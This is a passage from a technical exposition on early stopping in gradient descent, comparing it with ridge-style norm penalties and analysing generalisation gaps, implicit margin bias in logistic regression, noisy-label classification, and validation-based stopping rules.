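Suppose G = R = 1 and n = 10,000, and we take 10,000 steps of size 0.01, so that t = 100. The weights may then be as far as 100 from the origin, but their average distance from v_t is at most 8. The bound on the gap no longer includes the shared movement from the origin to v_t, only the variation between samples.

With this change of centre, after n steps of size 1/(GR√n), the average loss of early-stopped gradient descent exceeds that of any fixed u by at most order GR(‖u‖² + 1)/√n, up to logarithms. If we know ‖u‖ in advance, making the step size proportional to it replaces ‖u‖² + 1 with ‖u‖. Amir and colleagues also prove that no other path fixed in advance is guaranteed to stay closer to the actual weights by more than a logarithmic factor for every convex loss with limited slope.

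For smooth losses the term from overshooting disappears, and the average distance is at most GRt/√n. For logistic loss with t = 100 and n = 10,000, this is 1, while the limit on the distance from the origin is 11.8. A ball of radius 1 has a gap bound of 2 × 1/100 = 0.02, the same as the stability bound. A full proof needs a slightly larger ball that contains the weights on almost every sample, which adds a logarithmic factor. So most of the difference between 0.24 and 0.02 comes from where we centre the ball, not from a limitation of Rademacher complexity.

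For losses with corners, a ball around the new centre v_t gives a better bound on the gap than stability does. With n steps of size 1/√n, replacing one example can move the weights by a constant distance, so the stability bound doesn't shrink as n grows. The weights' distance from v_t is also constant, up to logarithmic factors, but a ball of constant radius around a fixed centre has complexity of order 1/√n, so its bound on the gap does shrink.

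### Training time in an experiment

Experiments by Lin and colleagues illustrate why training time matters more than the number of passes over the data. They trained predictors with the hinge loss on 1,000 examples from the Adult data set, using features defined by a Gaussian kernel. With a fixed step size of 1/√n, the test error was lowest before 20 passes and then rose markedly. With a step size of 1/(4√k) at step k, they saw no overfitting in 100 passes.

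Each pass with the fixed step size adds about 32 to the training time. All 100 passes with the shrinking step size add only about 158 in total, roughly as much as five passes with the fixed one. The shrinking-step run may not have trained for long enough to overfit.

### Convex losses without a linear score

The change of centre works because the loss depends on the weights only through a linear score. Other convex losses can have a large worst-case gap within a ball unless the number of examples grows with the number of weights. Burla and Livni construct such a loss with 6n weights and run gradient descent on it, using a projection to keep the weights in the unit ball. Even though the norm is bounded, the excess loss after t > √n steps is at least of order √(t/n^1.5) with probability at least one half. This lower bound grows with t until it reaches a constant at t of order n^1.5.

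For linear predictors in the same ball, the average gap is at most 2GR/√n however long training lasts. In Burla and Livni's example, by contrast, limiting the norm by projection does not keep the gap small, so the stopping time still matters. Their lower bound does not cover smooth losses, for which the best known upper bound on the gap is still of order t/n.

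## Is stopping early the same as penalising the weight norm?

Stopping early is not quite the same as penalising the weight norm. A norm penalty of strength λ gives the same general bounds on the weight norm and the generalisation gap as stopping gradient descent at t = 1/λ, and with squared loss the weights are also similar. But a norm penalty noticeably shrinks the weights in strong directions, where early stopping hardly changes them. Either method can therefore predict better, depending on which directions contain the signal.

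### How a norm penalty limits the gap

Let u_λ be the weight vector that minimises the penalised training loss

L̂(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖².

With squared loss, this is ridge regression. Some papers leave out the factor ½, and their values of λ are doubled here.

The penalised loss of u_λ is no higher than that of u = 0, which is L̂(0). If the loss is never negative, it follows that

‖u_λ‖ ≤ √(2L̂(0)/λ).

At t = 1/λ, this limit on the norm equals √(2tL̂(0)), the limit for gradient descent. If we choose λ before seeing the data, the Rademacher bound applies directly and limits the average gap to the same values as for gradient descent. For example, with logistic loss, R = 1 and n = 10,000, the average gap is at most 0.24 at λ = 0.01.

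The penalty also makes the objective strongly convex. At distance d from the minimiser, the penalised loss is at least (λ/2)d² above its minimum. For every u, this means

L̂(u_λ) + (λ/2)‖u_λ − u‖² + (λ/2)‖u_λ‖² ≤ L̂(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖².

Dropping the third term on the left gives the comparison inequality for gradient descent at t = 1/λ, so bounds that follow from that inequality at a fixed time also hold for the penalised solution. In the fixed-X setting, Paik and colleagues' excess-loss bound for penalised solutions is twice their bound for early stopping. The factor of 2 comes from a simpler proof that doesn't use strong convexity, not from a weakness of penalties.

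Strong convexity also gives a stability bound. Suppose we replace one training example and minimise again, which moves the solution a distance d. By strong convexity, each solution beats the other by at least (λ/2)d² on its own objective, so the two advantages add up to at least λd². The objectives differ only in the replaced example, which has weight 1/n, so the advantages add up to at most 2GRd/n. Hence d is at most 2GR/(λn), and

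average gap ≤ 2G²R²/(λn).

This is again the gradient descent bound with 1/λ in place of t. Unlike the gradient descent proof, its proof doesn't need a smooth loss, so it covers the hinge loss without requiring tiny steps. However, the bound applies to the exact minimiser, which an algorithm still has to find.

### Shrinkage in each direction

With squared loss, we can compare the two methods one direction at a time. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, ridge regression minimises ½s(w − ŵ)² + (λ/2)w², where ŵ is the least-squares value. The solution is w = ŵ · s/(s + λ). With λ = 1/t, ridge reaches a fraction st/(1 + st) of ŵ, while gradient flow reaches 1 − exp(−st) after time t.

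Ali and colleagues show that stopping at time t gives exactly the same weights as a penalty whose strength varies by direction, with strength s/(exp(st) − 1) in each direction. The last column of the table gives this strength as a multiple of 1/t.

| st | Fraction fitted by gradient flow | Fraction fitted by ridge, λ = 1/t | Penalty equivalent to stopping at t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.95/t |
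| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.58/t |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.0005/t |

Early stopping and ridge regression give nearly the same weights in directions with small eigenvalues. In directions with large eigenvalues, early stopping barely shrinks the weight, while ridge still removes 9% of it at st = 10. No single λ can match early stopping in directions with different eigenvalues.

Gradient flow always fits at least as much as ridge at λ = 1/t, and Ali and colleagues calculate that it fits at most 1.30 times as much, with the largest ratio near st = 1.8. The average gap for fixed inputs is 2σ²/n times the sum of the fitted fractions, so gradient flow's gap is also between 1 and 1.30 times ridge's. The ratio of the weight norms has the same limits on every sample, and the angle between the two weight vectors is less than 8°.

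### How close are the predictions?

The fitted fractions also limit the excess loss. At λ = 1/t, gradient flow leaves less signal unlearnt than ridge, so its squared bias is no larger, and its variance is at most 1.30² ≈ 1.69 times as large. Ali and colleagues conclude that its excess loss is at most 1.69 times that of ridge at every training time. For fixed inputs, this limit holds for any true weights, provided the labels follow a linear rule plus uncorrelated noise of equal variance. Ridge's excess loss has no similar limit relative to that of gradient flow, because ridge can leave far more of a strong signal unlearnt.

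For new inputs, the same bound is proved only on average over random true weights with an isotropic distribution, so the signal has the same expected strength in every direction. If we also choose the best t and the best λ separately, the average excess loss of gradient flow is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge.

The difference was much smaller in their simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 independent Gaussian features. They compared the average squared error in the weights, which for such features equals the excess loss on new inputs. At λ = 1/t, the error of gradient flow was at most 1.22 times that of ridge, and the lowest errors of the two methods differed by 0.4%. When they compared solutions of equal norm instead, the ratio never exceeded 1.005, but they don't explain why this match is closer.

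Other losses have no such formulas, but Wu and colleagues, in the same paper as their guarantee for early-stopped logistic regression, compare the two methods for any smooth convex loss. With λ = 1/t, they apply the comparison inequality to w_t with u = u_λ, and the penalised version to u_λ with u = w_t. Adding the two inequalities cancels both training losses and the terms in ‖u_λ‖², which leaves

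‖w_t − u_λ‖ ≤ ‖w_t‖/√2.

The angle between the two weight vectors is therefore at most 45°, and the norm of w_t is between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of u_λ. This holds for every sample and training time, without assumptions about how the data were generated. But the two predictors can still differ a lot. If the inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, two linear classifiers at an angle of 45° disagree on a quarter of them.

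Wu and colleagues note that no general result can be much stronger, because some convex losses have many minimisers and the two methods may approach different ones. On separable data, the two methods' logistic-regression weights can move arbitrarily far apart.

Paik and colleagues compare penalised training losses instead of weights. Combining the comparison inequality with ‖w_t‖² ≤ 2‖w_t − u‖² + 2‖u‖² gives

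L̂(w_t) + ‖w_t‖²/(4t) ≤ L̂(u) + ‖u‖²/t for every u.

The left-hand side is the penalised loss of gradient descent at λ = 1/(2t). It is at least the minimum for that penalty and, by the inequality, at most the minimum for λ = 2/t. The paper calls this pair of minima a training envelope.

They tested this with linear, logistic and Poisson regression (the last predicts counts), using 200 examples with 20 features and 100 examples with 200 features. The penalised loss of gradient descent stayed close to the lower edge of the envelope. Its expected loss for fixed inputs was closer overall to that of the penalised solution with λ = 1/(2t) than to that of the solution with λ = 2/t. The fitted fractions for squared loss suggest a reason. At st = 1, gradient flow fits 0.63 of a direction, while ridge fits 0.67 with λ = 1/(2t) and 0.33 with λ = 2/t.

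The lowest expected losses of the two methods were close in every case, and neither was consistently better. However, the features were independent with equal variance, and the true weights were equally spread over them. The experiments therefore did not cover signals concentrated in a few strong directions, where the theory predicts the largest differences.

The correspondence extends to a sequence of tasks. Karpel and Soudry (2026), in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, study a learner that sees one task's data at a time and starts each task from the weights it learnt on the previous one. The matching penalty is on the distance from those weights, not from zero. They assume independent features of equal variance, and true weights for each task drawn from one common distribution. If the number of steps per task is fixed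 and the step size is proportional to (ln T)/T for T tasks, the expected loss of gradient descent matches that of the best penalty to within order 1/T. In simulations with 80 features and 50 examples per task, the two losses coincided. This is plausible because the training time per task is short, and the two methods fit nearly the same fraction when st is small.

### Where the signal lies

For fixed inputs, the best fraction of a direction to fit is the same for both methods. If θ_j is the true weight in direction j, this fraction is

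ns_jθ_j²/(ns_jθ_j² + σ²).

Ridge reaches it with λ = σ²/(nθ_j²), and gradient flow reaches it at the best stopping time t_j* from the earlier calculation. The methods differ in whether a single λ or stopping time can be right for all directions.

A single ridge penalty λ can be best in every direction if θ_j² is the same in all of them, because the best λ doesn't depend on the eigenvalue s_j. For a single stopping time t to be best in every direction, θ_j² must be proportional to (exp(s_j t) − 1)/s_j, which rises steeply with s_j. A direction with s_j t = 10 must have about 2,100 times the squared weight of one with s_j t = 0.1. Ali and colleagues express this in Bayesian terms. If the true weights are Gaussian with these variances, and the noise is also Gaussian, then gradient flow stopped at t has the lowest average squared error of any method. So no other method, including ridge, can be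 better for every possible signal.

To see how large the difference can become, let n = 1,000 and σ² = 1. One strong direction with s = 1 and θ = 1 contains all the signal, and 500 weak directions with s = 0.01 contain only noise. The table gives the averages for fixed inputs, with each method at its best setting.

| Method | Strong direction fitted | Weak directions fitted | Gap | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
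| Early stopping, t = 4.2 | 0.985 | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.0020 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.082 | 0.924 | 0.109 | 0.111 | 0.0125 |

Ridge's excess loss is about six times that of early stopping, and its generalisation gap is more than twice as wide. Ridge needs a large λ to keep out the noise in the weak directions, but this also removes part of the signal. The unlearnt fraction of a strong direction is roughly λ/s under ridge but exp(−st) under early stopping, so a little more training removes nearly all of it.

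Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) prove in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* that this advantage can grow with the sample size n. They measure excess loss on new inputs and consider problems in which the variance of the inputs along the i-th strongest direction is at most of order i^(−a), with a > 1. The number r measures how strongly the signal concentrates in the strong directions. With a suitable stopping time, the excess loss of gradient descent shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)), the best worst-case rate for any method. Ridge achieves this rate only up to r = 1, a limitation known as saturation. For larger r, its excess loss on some problems shrinks no faster than n^(−2a/(1+2a)), however well we choose λ.

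For a = 2 and r = 3, the exponents are 0.92 and 0.80. With a thousand times as many examples, the bound for gradient descent falls by a factor of about 590, and the bound for ridge regression by about 250. Since a is greater than 1 in this class of problems, the two exponents differ by less than ⅓.

The same paper also shows that, for every λ ≥ 0, gradient descent stopped at a suitable time has an excess loss at most a constant times that of ridge. The time is 1/λ, or zero when there are too few examples for ridge to predict well. Ali and colleagues had left open whether their comparison for new inputs needs an isotropic signal, and this result largely settles the question. It allows signals of different strength in different directions, but the constant depends on the ratio of signal to noise and can exceed 1.69. The proof also makes more assumptions about the inputs, which must be linear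 combinations of independent features without heavy tails. It relies on exact formulas for squared loss, so the corresponding question for logistic regression is still open.

Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that unpenalised gradient descent has a higher average expected loss on new inputs than ridge with the best λ, whatever the stopping time, except in trivial cases such as when all positive eigenvalues are equal. They therefore say that an optimal explicit penalty is nearly efficient and that early stopping cannot be.

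Both results can hold because Stark and Steinberger assume an isotropic signal, for which ridge with the best λ has the lowest average expected loss of any method. Early stopping must then be at least slightly worse, but Ali and colleagues show that its excess loss is at most 22% higher, and in their simulation it was less than 1% higher. Wu and colleagues compare how fast the excess loss shrinks with n, and a fixed factor such as 1.22 doesn't affect that rate. Their examples where ridge does much worse require a signal concentrated in strong directions. Stark and Steinberger acknowledge that their results can fail for such signals, for example when the true weights point along the leading eigenvector.

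Early stopping has only slightly higher excess loss than ridge when the signal is isotropic, but ridge can have several times the excess loss of early stopping when the signal lies in a few strong directions. This comparison assumes we can find the best stopping time and the best λ equally well.

### Using both at once

Gradient descent can also minimise the penalised loss. For squared loss, its fitted fraction of a direction with eigenvalue s is approximately

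s/(s + λ) · (1 − exp(−(s + λ)t)),

which rises from zero to the ridge value. Stark and Steinberger prove that if λ is at least the best ridge penalty λ* and the signal is isotropic, the average expected loss on new inputs falls throughout training, provided the step size is small enough. Stopping early then brings no statistical benefit. In their simulation with 1,000 features and 500 examples, the expected loss of unpenalised gradient descent was U-shaped, while with the best penalty it only fell.

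For fixed inputs, this follows from the fitted fractions. With an isotropic signal, the best fraction to fit is s/(s + λ*) in every direction. If λ is at least λ*, the fitted fraction rises towards its final value without passing the best one, so each step brings the predictor closer to the best fit. The sum of the fitted fractions also keeps rising, so the average gap widens until the end of training even though the expected loss falls.

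If λ is below λ*, every direction eventually passes its best fraction, and some finite stopping time again gives a lower expected loss than training to convergence. λ* is the noise variance divided by the product of n and the average squared true weight, so setting λ to λ* requires estimating both the noise and the signal.

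## What happens in classification with the logistic loss?

The logistic training loss has no minimum when the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some linear predictor classifies every training example correctly. Doubling the weights of such a predictor always lowers the loss, so gradient descent lengthens the weight vector for as long as it runs. Scaling up the weights doesn't change how any input is classified, but it makes the predictor more confident, even on the inputs it gets wrong. The expected logistic loss can therefore rise while the error rate stays the same or falls. Further training can also raise the error rate if the labels are noisy and there are enough features to fit the noise.

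### One feature and a mislabelled region

Suppose a single feature x equals 1 for 99% of inputs and −1 for the rest, and every label is +1. A predictor with w > 0 is right at x = 1 and wrong at x = −1, so the inputs at −1 act as a small mislabelled region. No other weight does better, because the predictor has no intercept.

A sample of 100 examples has a 37% chance of missing the region. If it does, the training data are separable, and gradient flow on the logistic loss follows dw/dt = 1/(1 + exp(w)). The solution satisfies w + exp(w) = 1 + t, so w is close to ln t for large t.

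| Training time | Weight | Training loss | Expected loss | Gap | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.496 | 0.500 | 0.004 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.107 | 0.129 | 0.022 | 1% |
| 103 | 4.60 | 0.010 | 0.056 | 0.046 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.001 | 0.070 | 0.069 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 1% |

The loss at x = −1 exceeds the loss at x = 1 by exactly w, so the gap is 0.01w. The gap and the Rademacher bound's norm term, 2w/√n, both grow in proportion to the weight norm, but the norm term is twenty times larger. The expected loss is lowest at w = ln 99 ≈ 4.6, where the predicted probability of a correct label equals the true rate of 99%. At larger w the predictor is overconfident, but the expected loss rises so slowly during training that it passes 0.69, its value at w = 0, only when t is about 10³⁰.

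If the sample instead contains exactly one example from the region, the training loss has a minimum at w = ln 99, where the weight stops growing. The gap is zero throughout training.

### The direction of the weights

With several features, the direction of the weights can change as well as their length. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where the direction ends up. Let q be the shortest weight vector whose scores have the right sign and a size of at least 1 on every training example. Its direction maximises the smallest margin in the training set, and its length is 1/γ, where γ is that largest possible smallest margin. For any separable data set and a small enough step size, the weights are

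w_t = q ln t + a remainder,

and for almost every data set the remainder stays bounded. The weight norm therefore grows like (ln t)/γ. For γ = 0.1 and t = 1,000,000, this is about 138, far below the general limit of 1.18√t = 1,180 for logistic loss.

The weights grow logarithmically because the loss has an exponential tail. An example with a large score z of the right sign contributes to the gradient in proportion to about exp(−z), so a score of 10 contributes about 150 times less than a score of 5. As the weights get longer, the differences between scores widen, and almost all of the gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margins, known as support vectors. The weights become a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients, plus a remainder that matters less and less. The maximum-margin solution has the same form. If the support vectors' scores grow like ln t, their gradient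 contributions shrink like exp(−ln t) = 1/t, which is the rate of change of ln t, so logarithmic growth is self-consistent.

The training loss has no explicit margin term. An algorithm's tendency to prefer one solution among the many that fit the data is called its implicit bias, and it varies between algorithms. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, converged to a different separating direction.

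The direction converges much more slowly than the loss. For almost every data set, the training loss falls like 1/t while the angle to the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/ln t. Halving the angle therefore requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, extended the result to non-separable data. They divide any training set into a separable part and a remainder in which no direction improves one example without making another worse. The weights converge to a finite optimum within the space spanned by the remainder. At right angles to that space, they grow like ln t towards the maximum-margin direction for the separable part. If the separable part is empty, as in the one-feature sample with an example from the mislabelled region, the weights stay bounded.

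### Margin bounds on the error rate

Doubling every weight doesn't change the predicted classes, so it shouldn't change a bound on the error rate. It does change the bound on the logistic gap, but we can use the same theorem to derive a bound that stays the same.

The number of errors has no finite G, so we replace it with the ramp loss. This is 1 when the score has the wrong sign, falls linearly to 0 as the correct score rises from 0 to a threshold s, and stays at 0 from there on. It changes by at most 1/s per unit of score, so G = 1/s. It is never below the error, and it is never above the loss that charges 1 for every correct score under s. With probability at least 1 − δ, every w of norm at most B therefore satisfies

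error rate ≤ share of training examples with correct score below s + 2BR/(s√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Only the ratio B/s matters, because doubling the weights doubles all the scores, and doubling s as well leaves the bound unchanged. In terms of the margin γ = s/B, the middle term is 2R/(γ√n). For R = 1, γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, it is 0.2, whether the weight norm is 10 or 1,000.

If we replace the 2 with a 4 and add the small extra term mentioned earlier, the bound of Kakade and colleagues holds for all thresholds at once, so we can choose the threshold after training. A higher threshold makes the middle term smaller, but more training examples fall below the threshold.

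When almost all training examples have a large margin, the error rate is much lower than this bound. *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (Cortes, Mohri and Suresh, 2020) proves bounds for general sets of predictors in which the share of low-margin examples multiplies the main complexity term, so the term vanishes when the share is zero. For linear classifiers, *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) gives the best possible bound up to a constant factor. If R = 1 and every training example has a margin above γ, the main term of that bound is of order ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n). For γ = 0.1, this is 0.056 at n = 10,000 and 0.001 at n = 1,000,000, compared with 0.1 and 0.01 for 1/(γ√n).

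A predictor can fit every training label and still not have a useful margin bound. In the earlier example with coin-flip labels and orthogonal inputs, here of length 1, the first gradient step gives the maximum-margin direction. Its margin is 1/√n on every training example, so the middle term of the ramp-loss bound is 2 for every n, which is consistent with the true error rate of 50%. We can tell from the margin, but not from the training error, that the predictor has fitted noise.

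### Rising loss with falling error

Soudry and colleagues show that if the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually grows like ln t, because that example's score keeps growing with the wrong sign. Meanwhile, the error rate may improve as the margin on the training data increases.

They observed both trends in a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. Between 50 and 4,000 passes over the data, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, but the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The norm of the last layer's weights grew from 13.6 to 27.5. The theorem covers a network's last layer only if the layers below stop changing, so the experiment illustrates the linear result but doesn't test it directly.

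### Noisy labels and more features than examples

The error rate doesn't always improve. Wu and colleagues (2025) study logistic regression in a model where long training harms both the loss and the error rate. The inputs are Gaussian, and an input x has the label +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w*·x)), where w* is the true weight vector. The true scores w*·x are of moderate size, so even w* misclassifies a constant share of new examples. But the inputs vary in at least n directions, so the n training examples are almost surely separable, and gradient descent can fit every label, including the noisy ones.

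The paper measures a third quantity besides the loss and the error rate. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)) and the true one. In this model the three are related by

excess error ≤ 2√(calibration error) ≤ √(2 × excess logistic loss).

An excess logistic loss of 0.02 therefore guarantees a calibration error of at most 0.01 and an excess classification error of at most 0.2. The reverse does not hold, because a predictor can classify well even when its probabilities are badly wrong.

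Wu and colleagues prove that with the best stopping time, the excess logistic loss tends to zero as n grows, for every problem in this model. The other two measures then tend to zero too. The proof uses the guarantee against a fixed vector u from the section on early stopping. The vector u equals w* on the k components that contribute most to the true score and is zero on the rest. Increasing k slowly with n makes the loss from the omitted components tend to zero while keeping the norm of u small enough for the Rademacher bound.

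This works even if w* has infinite length. Suppose the inputs have variance 1/i² along the i-th direction, and every component of w* equals 1. The excess loss then shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors. If the components instead fall off like 1/i, w* has finite length and a second theorem gives a rate of n^(−2/3). Choosing either stopping time again requires knowing the true weights.

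If training never stops, the expected logistic loss tends to infinity and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. The same happens for any sequence of weights whose norm grows without limit while their direction converges, even if it converges to the direction of w*. Predicted probabilities then tend to 0 or 1, and if the true probability is 0.8, the squared difference from either is at least 0.04. Both problems come from the norm of the weights alone, and rescaling the weights could fix them if their direction were right.

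Rescaling can't lower the error rate. For a narrower class of problems, Wu and colleagues state a lower bound on the excess error of every classifier that gets all the training labels right. The bound applies when the signal lies in k directions, n is at least of order k ln k, and the total number of directions is of order n ln n. With high probability, the excess error is then at least of order 1/√(ln n). By this bound, halving the excess error would require raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand examples to a trillion. An early-stopped predictor needs only polynomially many examples to reach a given excess error. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the excess error of the maximum-margin classifier may not shrink at all.

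Their simulation has 2,000 features and 1,000 examples. The i-th feature has variance 1/i². The first 100 true weights are 1 and the rest are 0. Even the true weights misclassify about 29% of new examples. The excess logistic loss and excess error were both small at a suitable stopping time, then grew as gradient descent went on to interpolate the training labels.

### Separable distributions

Shamir (2020), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the error rate. He assumes that the distribution itself is separable, so that one fixed direction classifies every possible example correctly with a margin of at least γ. For inputs of length at most 1, the error rate after training time t is then, up to constants and logarithms, at most

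1/(γ²t) + 1/(γ²n).

This bound holds at all training times simultaneously. Until t reaches about n, it falls at the same rate as the bound on the training loss. Afterwards it stays near 1/(γ²n), however long training continues. This is essentially the best rate any learning method can achieve in this setting.

The proof is simplest for the exponential loss exp(−y w·x), which has nearly the same tail as the logistic loss. Suppose the training loss has fallen to ε.

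- A vector of length ln(1/ε)/γ in the separating direction has a training loss of at most ε. By the limit of 2‖u‖ from the section on early stopping, the weight norm is at most 2 ln(1/ε)/γ.
- Since the average loss is ε, at most a share √ε of the training examples can have a loss above √ε. All others have a correct score of at least ½ ln(1/ε).
- Dividing the score by the norm gives these examples a margin of at least γ/4.

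Shamir also shows that ε is at most 1/(γ²t). For γ = 0.1 and t = 1,000,000, all but 1% of the training examples therefore have a margin of at least 0.025, and a margin bound then limits the error rate. Varying the share of excluded examples gives the full result. A reasonably large margin is enough for this argument, so the result does not depend on the slow convergence to the maximum-margin direction.

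For the expected loss, long training is less safe even when the distribution is separable. In 2023, Schliserman and Koren, in *Tight Risk Bounds for Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for smooth convex losses with an exponential tail, such as logistic loss, the expected loss is at most of order

(ln t)²/(γ²t) + (ln t)²/(γ²n),

again up to logarithms in n. Their proof uses the Rademacher complexity of a ball with radius of order (ln t)/γ, which contains the weights at time t. When the training loss is nearly zero, a localised bound depends on the square of the complexity, and so on B²/n instead of B/√n.

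The factor (ln t)² suggests that the loss can eventually get worse, and their matching lower bound confirms this for some losses with the same tail. They construct a distribution in which one rare type of example has probability 1/n, so a sample often misses it. To separate the common examples, gradient descent must develop a large weight that gives the rare type a score with the wrong sign. The loss in this construction grows quadratically with the size of a wrong score, whereas logistic loss grows only linearly, so a misclassified example adds a term of order ln t, as in the one-feature example.

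The bound deteriorates much sooner for losses with heavier tails. If the loss falls only as 1/z² for a large correct score z, the bound on the expected loss is of order (1/√t + √t/n)/γ. This bound is lowest at t = n and becomes useless at about t = n², whereas the exponential-tail bound becomes useless only when ln t is of order γ√n.

Label noise explains why Shamir's conclusion differs from that of Wu and colleagues. In a separable distribution, one direction has a margin of γ on every sample, however large, so the margin bound tightens as the sample grows. With noisy labels, no direction separates the whole distribution. A classifier that fits a large noisy sample has to use accidental features of individual inputs, which can leave its margin too small for a useful bound, as with the coin-flip labels.

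Noise alone is not enough to raise the error rate. In the one-feature example, no weight can separate the whole distribution, but the error rate stays at 1% throughout training because the model has no other direction in which to fit noise. Even with many features, the maximum-margin classifier can fit noisy labels with little harm for some input distributions.

### Gaussian mixtures with flipped labels

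Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) show in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* that early stopping can achieve the best possible rate with noisy labels. In their model, the two classes are Gaussian clusters with opposite centres, and each label is flipped with probability p < ½. They stop gradient descent when the weight norm first reaches four times that of the best linear classifier, suitably scaled. This rule also requires knowing the distribution.

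If the within-cluster variance along the i-th direction decays like i^(−2a), with a > ½, the excess error is of order n^(−2a/(2a+1)). If the variances decay exponentially, it is of order (ln n)/n. No method, linear or otherwise, can guarantee a faster rate for all the cluster centres considered.

Flipped labels make the proof harder because the logistic model no longer fits. Far from the boundary between the clusters, the true probability of a label approaches 1 − p, while the model's probability approaches 1. No linear score gives the right probabilities everywhere, so a bound based on perfect calibration would never reach zero. Buna and colleagues instead compare the logistic loss with the lowest a linear predictor can reach. They show that, close to this minimum, the excess error is at most proportional to the excess logistic loss, without the square root in the earlier inequality.

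They also prove that when the number of features d is much larger than n, every linear classifier that fits all the training labels has an excess error of at least order n/d. For d of order n ln n, this lower bound is of order 1/ln n. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they don't require the signal to lie in a few directions.

A rough calculation explains the ratio n/d. Suppose most features carry no signal, and each has variance 1. To fit a constant share of noisy labels, the weights v on these features must change about n scores by a constant amount. The squared changes in the training scores add up to at most about d‖v‖², so ‖v‖² must be at least of order n/d. On new inputs, v then adds random scores of size √(n/d). These flip predictions only where the true score is about that small, which is a share √(n/d) of inputs. Labels this close to the boundary are almost random, so each wrong prediction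 there adds only about √(n/d) in excess error. Multiplying this by the share of inputs affected gives a total excess error of about n/d.

Because the training inputs are nearly orthogonal on these features, some v of this size fits all the noisy labels. This suggests that the best interpolating classifier has an excess error of order 1/ln n when d is of order n ln n, and that Wu and colleagues' bound of 1/√(ln n) is too high. The main comparison still holds, because making an excess error of order 1/ln n small still takes exponentially many examples.

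In simulations with 972 examples, 3,888 features and 10% of labels flipped, the median excess error fell and then rose as training approached interpolation. This happened for both polynomially and exponentially decaying variances.

### When stopped and penalised weights drift apart

On separable data, training for longer and weakening a norm penalty towards zero both make the weights grow without limit and tend to the maximum-margin direction. The angle between the two methods' weights therefore tends to zero, but the distance between them may not. Wu and colleagues prove that the distance tends to zero, for a suitable penalty at each training time, if the support vectors with positive coefficients in the maximum-margin solution span the same space as all the training inputs. They also give a two-point example in which this condition fails and the distance tends to infinity.

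Both points have the label +1, and the inputs are (g, 0) and (g, h), with 0 < h < g < 1. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), which gives both points a margin of g. The first point alone determines this direction, so the second point has a coefficient of zero. But the second weight keeps growing, because increasing it still reduces the loss on the second point.

We can calculate how fast it grows with the exponential loss. Let a be the score of the first point, b the additional score of the second, and r = (h/g)². Dividing the two weights' rates of change under gradient flow gives db/da = r/(exp(b) + 1), and hence

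exp(b) + b = 1 + ra.

For the penalised solution, each weight is proportional to its own component of the gradient, which gives b/a = r/(exp(b) + 1), or

b(exp(b) + 1) = ra.

For large a, b is about ln(ra) under gradient flow but smaller by about ln ln(ra) under the penalty, so the difference grows without limit. If h = g/2 and a = 4,000, b is 6.9 for gradient flow and 5.2 for the penalised solution. At a = 4,000,000, the values are 13.8 and 11.4. A weaker penalty can make the second weight match its gradient-flow value, but at a = 4,000 this would make the first weight about seven times too large. Reaching a score of 4,000 on the first point takes a training time of more than exp(4,000), so no actual run would last long enough to show the difference growing.

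## How can one choose when to stop?

The usual way is to hold out some examples and watch the loss on them during training. This works for any loss and requires no knowledge of the distribution, but it leaves fewer examples for training. With other rules, one trains on every example and estimates or bounds the generalisation gap instead. To use most of these, one must know how noisy the labels are.

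### Held-out data

Suppose we save K weight vectors during training and keep the one with the lowest loss on m held-out examples. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of them, with the correction for comparing K predictors. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every validation loss is within

√(ln(2K/δ) / (2m))

of the corresponding expected loss. The expected loss of the chosen weights is then at most twice this amount above the lowest among the saved ones. With 2,000 validation examples and 95% confidence, that is 0.08 for 10 saved vectors and 0.10 for 1,000, so checking often costs little. The actual error is usually much smaller, because weights from neighbouring steps do well or badly on the same validation examples.

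Validation loss and validation error can give very different stopping times, as they would have in Soudry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment.

Holding out data for validation increases the loss more when there are few examples per feature. For Gaussian inputs with p features, n training examples and noise variance σ², the formula of Rosset and Tibshirani implies that a full least-squares fit has an average excess loss of σ²p/(n − p − 1). With σ² = 1, 50 features and 10,000 examples, holding out a fifth of the data raises this loss from 0.0050 to 0.0063. With only 100 examples, it rises from 1.02 to 1.72.

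Cross-validation reduces the waste. Five-fold cross-validation splits the data into five parts and trains five times, each time leaving out a different part and measuring the loss on it. We average the five loss curves, pick the best training time, and train again on all the data for that long. But the curves describe predictors trained on only 80% of the examples. With 50 features and 100 examples, they would show an excess loss near 1.72 at the end of training, compared with 1.02 for a predictor trained on all 100. They also tend to give a stopping time that is too early, because the best time for a direction increases with the number of examples.

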